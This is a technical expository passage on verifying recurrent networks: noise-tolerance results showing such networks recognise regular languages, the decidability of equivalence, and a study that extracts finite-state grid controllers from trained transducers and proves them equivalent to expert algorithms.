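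Noise of a fixed size prevents the regions from becoming ever smaller. Suppose a network has D hidden values between −1 and 1, noise can move each value anywhere within η of its computed value, and the network's answers are always correct. After any non-empty string, the possible hidden vectors fill at least a cube with sides of length 2η. If adding the same continuation to two strings leads to acceptance for one and rejection for the other, their cubes cannot overlap, because the network would have to give both answers from any shared vector. All the cubes lie in a larger cube with sides of length 2 + 2η, which has room for at most (1 + 1/η)^D cubes that don't overlap.

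The smallest equivalent DFA therefore has at most one more state than this, for the empty string. For the one-unit tanh network with η = 0.26, this bound is five states, but two are enough. For 100 units and η = 0.1, the bound is about 10^104 states.

Maass and Orponen extend the result to networks that sometimes answer incorrectly, provided the probability of a correct answer is at least 1/2 + ρ on every string, for some fixed ρ above 0. This condition resembles an isolated cut-point in a PFA. Under mild conditions on the noise, the network's language is then regular, even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited computing time. The theorem assumes that hidden vectors stay in a bounded space, so it does not cover ReLU networks whose values can grow without limit. Maass and Orponen also prove that every regular language has a network that recognises it without error under any noise below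 some positive limit.

The Turing machine simulation fails under noise because it stores the far end of the tape in the last digits of a number. In Siegelmann and Sontag's code, two stacks that first differ at the fifth symbol can have codes less than 0.002 apart, so noise of 0.001 can make them indistinguishable. Each pop also multiplies the existing error by 4. The proofs of undecidability need an unbounded tape, so the simulations they use cannot tolerate noise.

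### Is equivalence decidable for noise-tolerant networks?

An algorithm can check equivalence for networks with bounded hidden values that tolerate some noise, even if nobody knows how much. Suppose the network's answers stay correct when errors of up to some η above 0 disturb its hidden values and its output. The algorithm divides the space of hidden vectors into small cells and runs two searches in parallel:

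1. It tries strings in order of length and looks for one on which the network and the DFA differ.
2. Starting from the initial vector, it lists all pairs of a cell and a DFA state that the two machines might reach together, and checks whether they agree throughout each cell. If they do not, it starts again with smaller cells.

If the machines differ, the first search finds a string on which they disagree. If they agree, the second search succeeds once the cells are small enough compared with η, because every path through the cells is then a possible run of the network with noise. The cells paired with each DFA state form a region for the proof.

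If a network has no margin, both searches may run forever. This must happen for some networks, because the general problem is undecidable. The method is also impractical for large networks, since 100 units and cells of width 0.1 give 20^100 cells.

### Gaussian noise

The result changes if noise can occasionally be large, as with Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and has no upper limit. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that a network can then recognise a language reliably only if the language consists of a finite set of strings together with all strings that end in a member of another finite set. Whether a long string belongs to such a language depends only on its last few symbols. The language can be "all strings that end in 0", but not "all strings that begin with 0". The even-number language is also excluded,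 because a single 1 in the middle of a long string changes the answer.

The proof uses the fact that every update has at least a small chance c of moving the network to a random state that does not depend on its previous state. Each symbol therefore multiplies the difference between two probability distributions over hidden vectors by at most 1 − c. After enough symbols, the beginning of the string has almost no influence on the distribution.

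The effect can be very slow. Suppose noise moves the one-unit network into the wrong region with probability one in a million at each step. Its answer is then correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 0.000002)ⁿ/2

after n symbols. This is about 99.9% for 1,000 symbols but only 57% for a million. Rounding errors in digital hardware have a fixed limit, so a region proof with a large enough margin can still cover every string.

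### Learning controllers from behaviour traces

Researchers have obtained automata from some networks with learned weights and proved them equivalent to the networks. Papazov and colleagues mention a 2017 result by Cai, Shin and Song on networks that learn to call subprograms. Cai and colleagues' addition and sorting programs were recursive, so checking a finite number of cases proved them correct on all inputs. The training data had to show when each subprogram started and returned.

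Papazov and colleagues use less information. A hand-written expert controller moves over an unbounded grid and changes the symbols on it. The training traces record the symbol the controller reads at each step, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves, but not its internal state.

Their main model is the differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST), which has three matrices, A(x), B(x) and C(x), for each symbol x. When the DFST reads x, A(x) changes its hidden vector from h to A(x)h, while B(x) and C(x) turn the old vector h into scores for the possible symbols to write and moves. The DFST outputs the symbol and move with the highest scores.

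The update is linear, as in a weighted automaton. But choosing the highest score is not linear, and the controller's actions determine what it reads next, so the usual equivalence test for weighted automata does not apply.

Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared error between these scores and the expert's actions. The best networks matched every action of the expert in the following tests:

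| Task | Hidden units | Training traces | Longest training inputs | Longest test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Simulating Turing machines | 15 | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

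In the last task, the grid contains a description of a Turing machine and its input, and the controller has to simulate that machine. The training traces covered five machines, and the tests added five others. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers consisting only of 9s takes about 50 million actions, and the network got all of them right.

### Extracting the controllers

Papazov and colleagues extract controllers in two ways. Metric extraction groups nearby hidden vectors into states, as van Rossem and Saxe did, by linking any two that are within a distance ε. If a symbol leads from one state to several others, the method merges those others. If two members of a state take different actions on the same symbol, it halves ε and starts again. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges the remaining equivalent states.

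The other method, annealing, needs a variant of the DFST in which the initial vector and every column of the matrices contain probabilities. Further training with an increasingly strong penalty pushes each column towards a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The largest entry in each column then gives the next state or action. Neither method uses the expert's internal states.

The extracted controllers are small finite-state machines, but they can use the grid as unlimited memory, so no algorithm can calculate a safe test length for every pair of grid controllers. Papazov and colleagues prove this with the same reduction from the halting problem as for ordinary string-reading programs, using two controllers whose final actions differ only if a simulated Turing machine halts in no more steps than the input has symbols.

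The product construction can compare two controllers on all sequences of symbols, but many of these sequences never occur on the grid. It may therefore report a difference that has no effect.

### Eight equivalence proofs

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that an extracted controller takes the same actions as the expert on every valid input, however long. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them.

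Each proof divides the expert's algorithm into phases and assigns a set of the extracted controller's states to each phase. For every possible step from one phase to the next, a program checks that both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move and enter states that belong to the next phase. The phases have the same role as regions of hidden vectors in a proof for a single network.

| Task | States, metric extraction | Checks | States, annealing | Checks |
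|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 22 | 50 | 17 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 52 | 266 | – | – |
| Binary multiplication | 61 | 130 | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal multiplication | 182 | 1,509 | – | – |
| Simulating Turing machines | 44 | 160 | 28 | 162 |

The checks cover all inputs only if the list of phases is complete, and a mathematical argument about the grid's contents shows that it is. In binary addition, the expert adds the digits of the second number to the first, starting from the right. After k digits, the grid holds the first number plus the value of those k digits. For 3 + 5, or 11 + 101 in binary, the total starts at 3 and becomes 4, 4 and then 8. Induction on k shows that the grid holds the correct total for numbers of any length, and determines which symbols the controllers can read in each phase.

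The handling of a carry shows why this argument is necessary. To carry a 1, both controllers replace each 1 with a 0 and move left until they reach a 0 or a blank cell, where they write a 1 and move down. The expert then enters its state 7, which has an instruction for reading a plus sign. If the 1 replaced a 0, the controller from metric extraction enters its state 19, which has no such instruction. The difference doesn't matter because the next cell is always blank after a carry.

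### From the extracted controller to the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted controllers. Papazov and colleagues need further assumptions to show that the networks themselves are correct on all inputs. Their measurements support these assumptions but do not prove them.

Metric extraction relies on the assumption that no further run of the network would change the extracted controller. The evidence is that the controller stopped changing as more runs were added. The last change came within the first 4 of 100 runs for binary addition, but only after about 1,870 of 2,000 for decimal multiplication, so the evidence for multiplication is much weaker. A region proof would replace this assumption by showing that every vector in each region stays on the right path, including vectors that no test has reached.

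For annealing, they assume that the hidden vector always stays close enough to a vector with a single 1 that the correct action scores highest. After annealing, every column of the arithmetic networks had less than 1.2 × 10^−7 of its weight in the wrong entries. In exact arithmetic, the misplaced weight in the hidden vector can grow by at most that amount per step. For about 4 million steps it therefore stays below one half, which is enough to keep the actions correct, but some of the additions in the tests take 50 million steps.

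Unlike tanh, a linear update does not automatically pull the hidden vector back towards the correct values. Weight on a wrong state returns to the correct one only when both states lead to the same next state. This may happen often enough to keep the error small forever, but proving it would require analyzing all possible runs.

Rounding could remove the problem. If every column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the arithmetic preserves these values, the network performs exactly the same steps as the extracted controller. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax produces such columns when the largest score is at least 128 above the others, because the remaining probabilities round to 0. The longest annealing runs came close, with entries that should be 0 as small as the smallest positive number the format can represent, but did not reach exact zeros.
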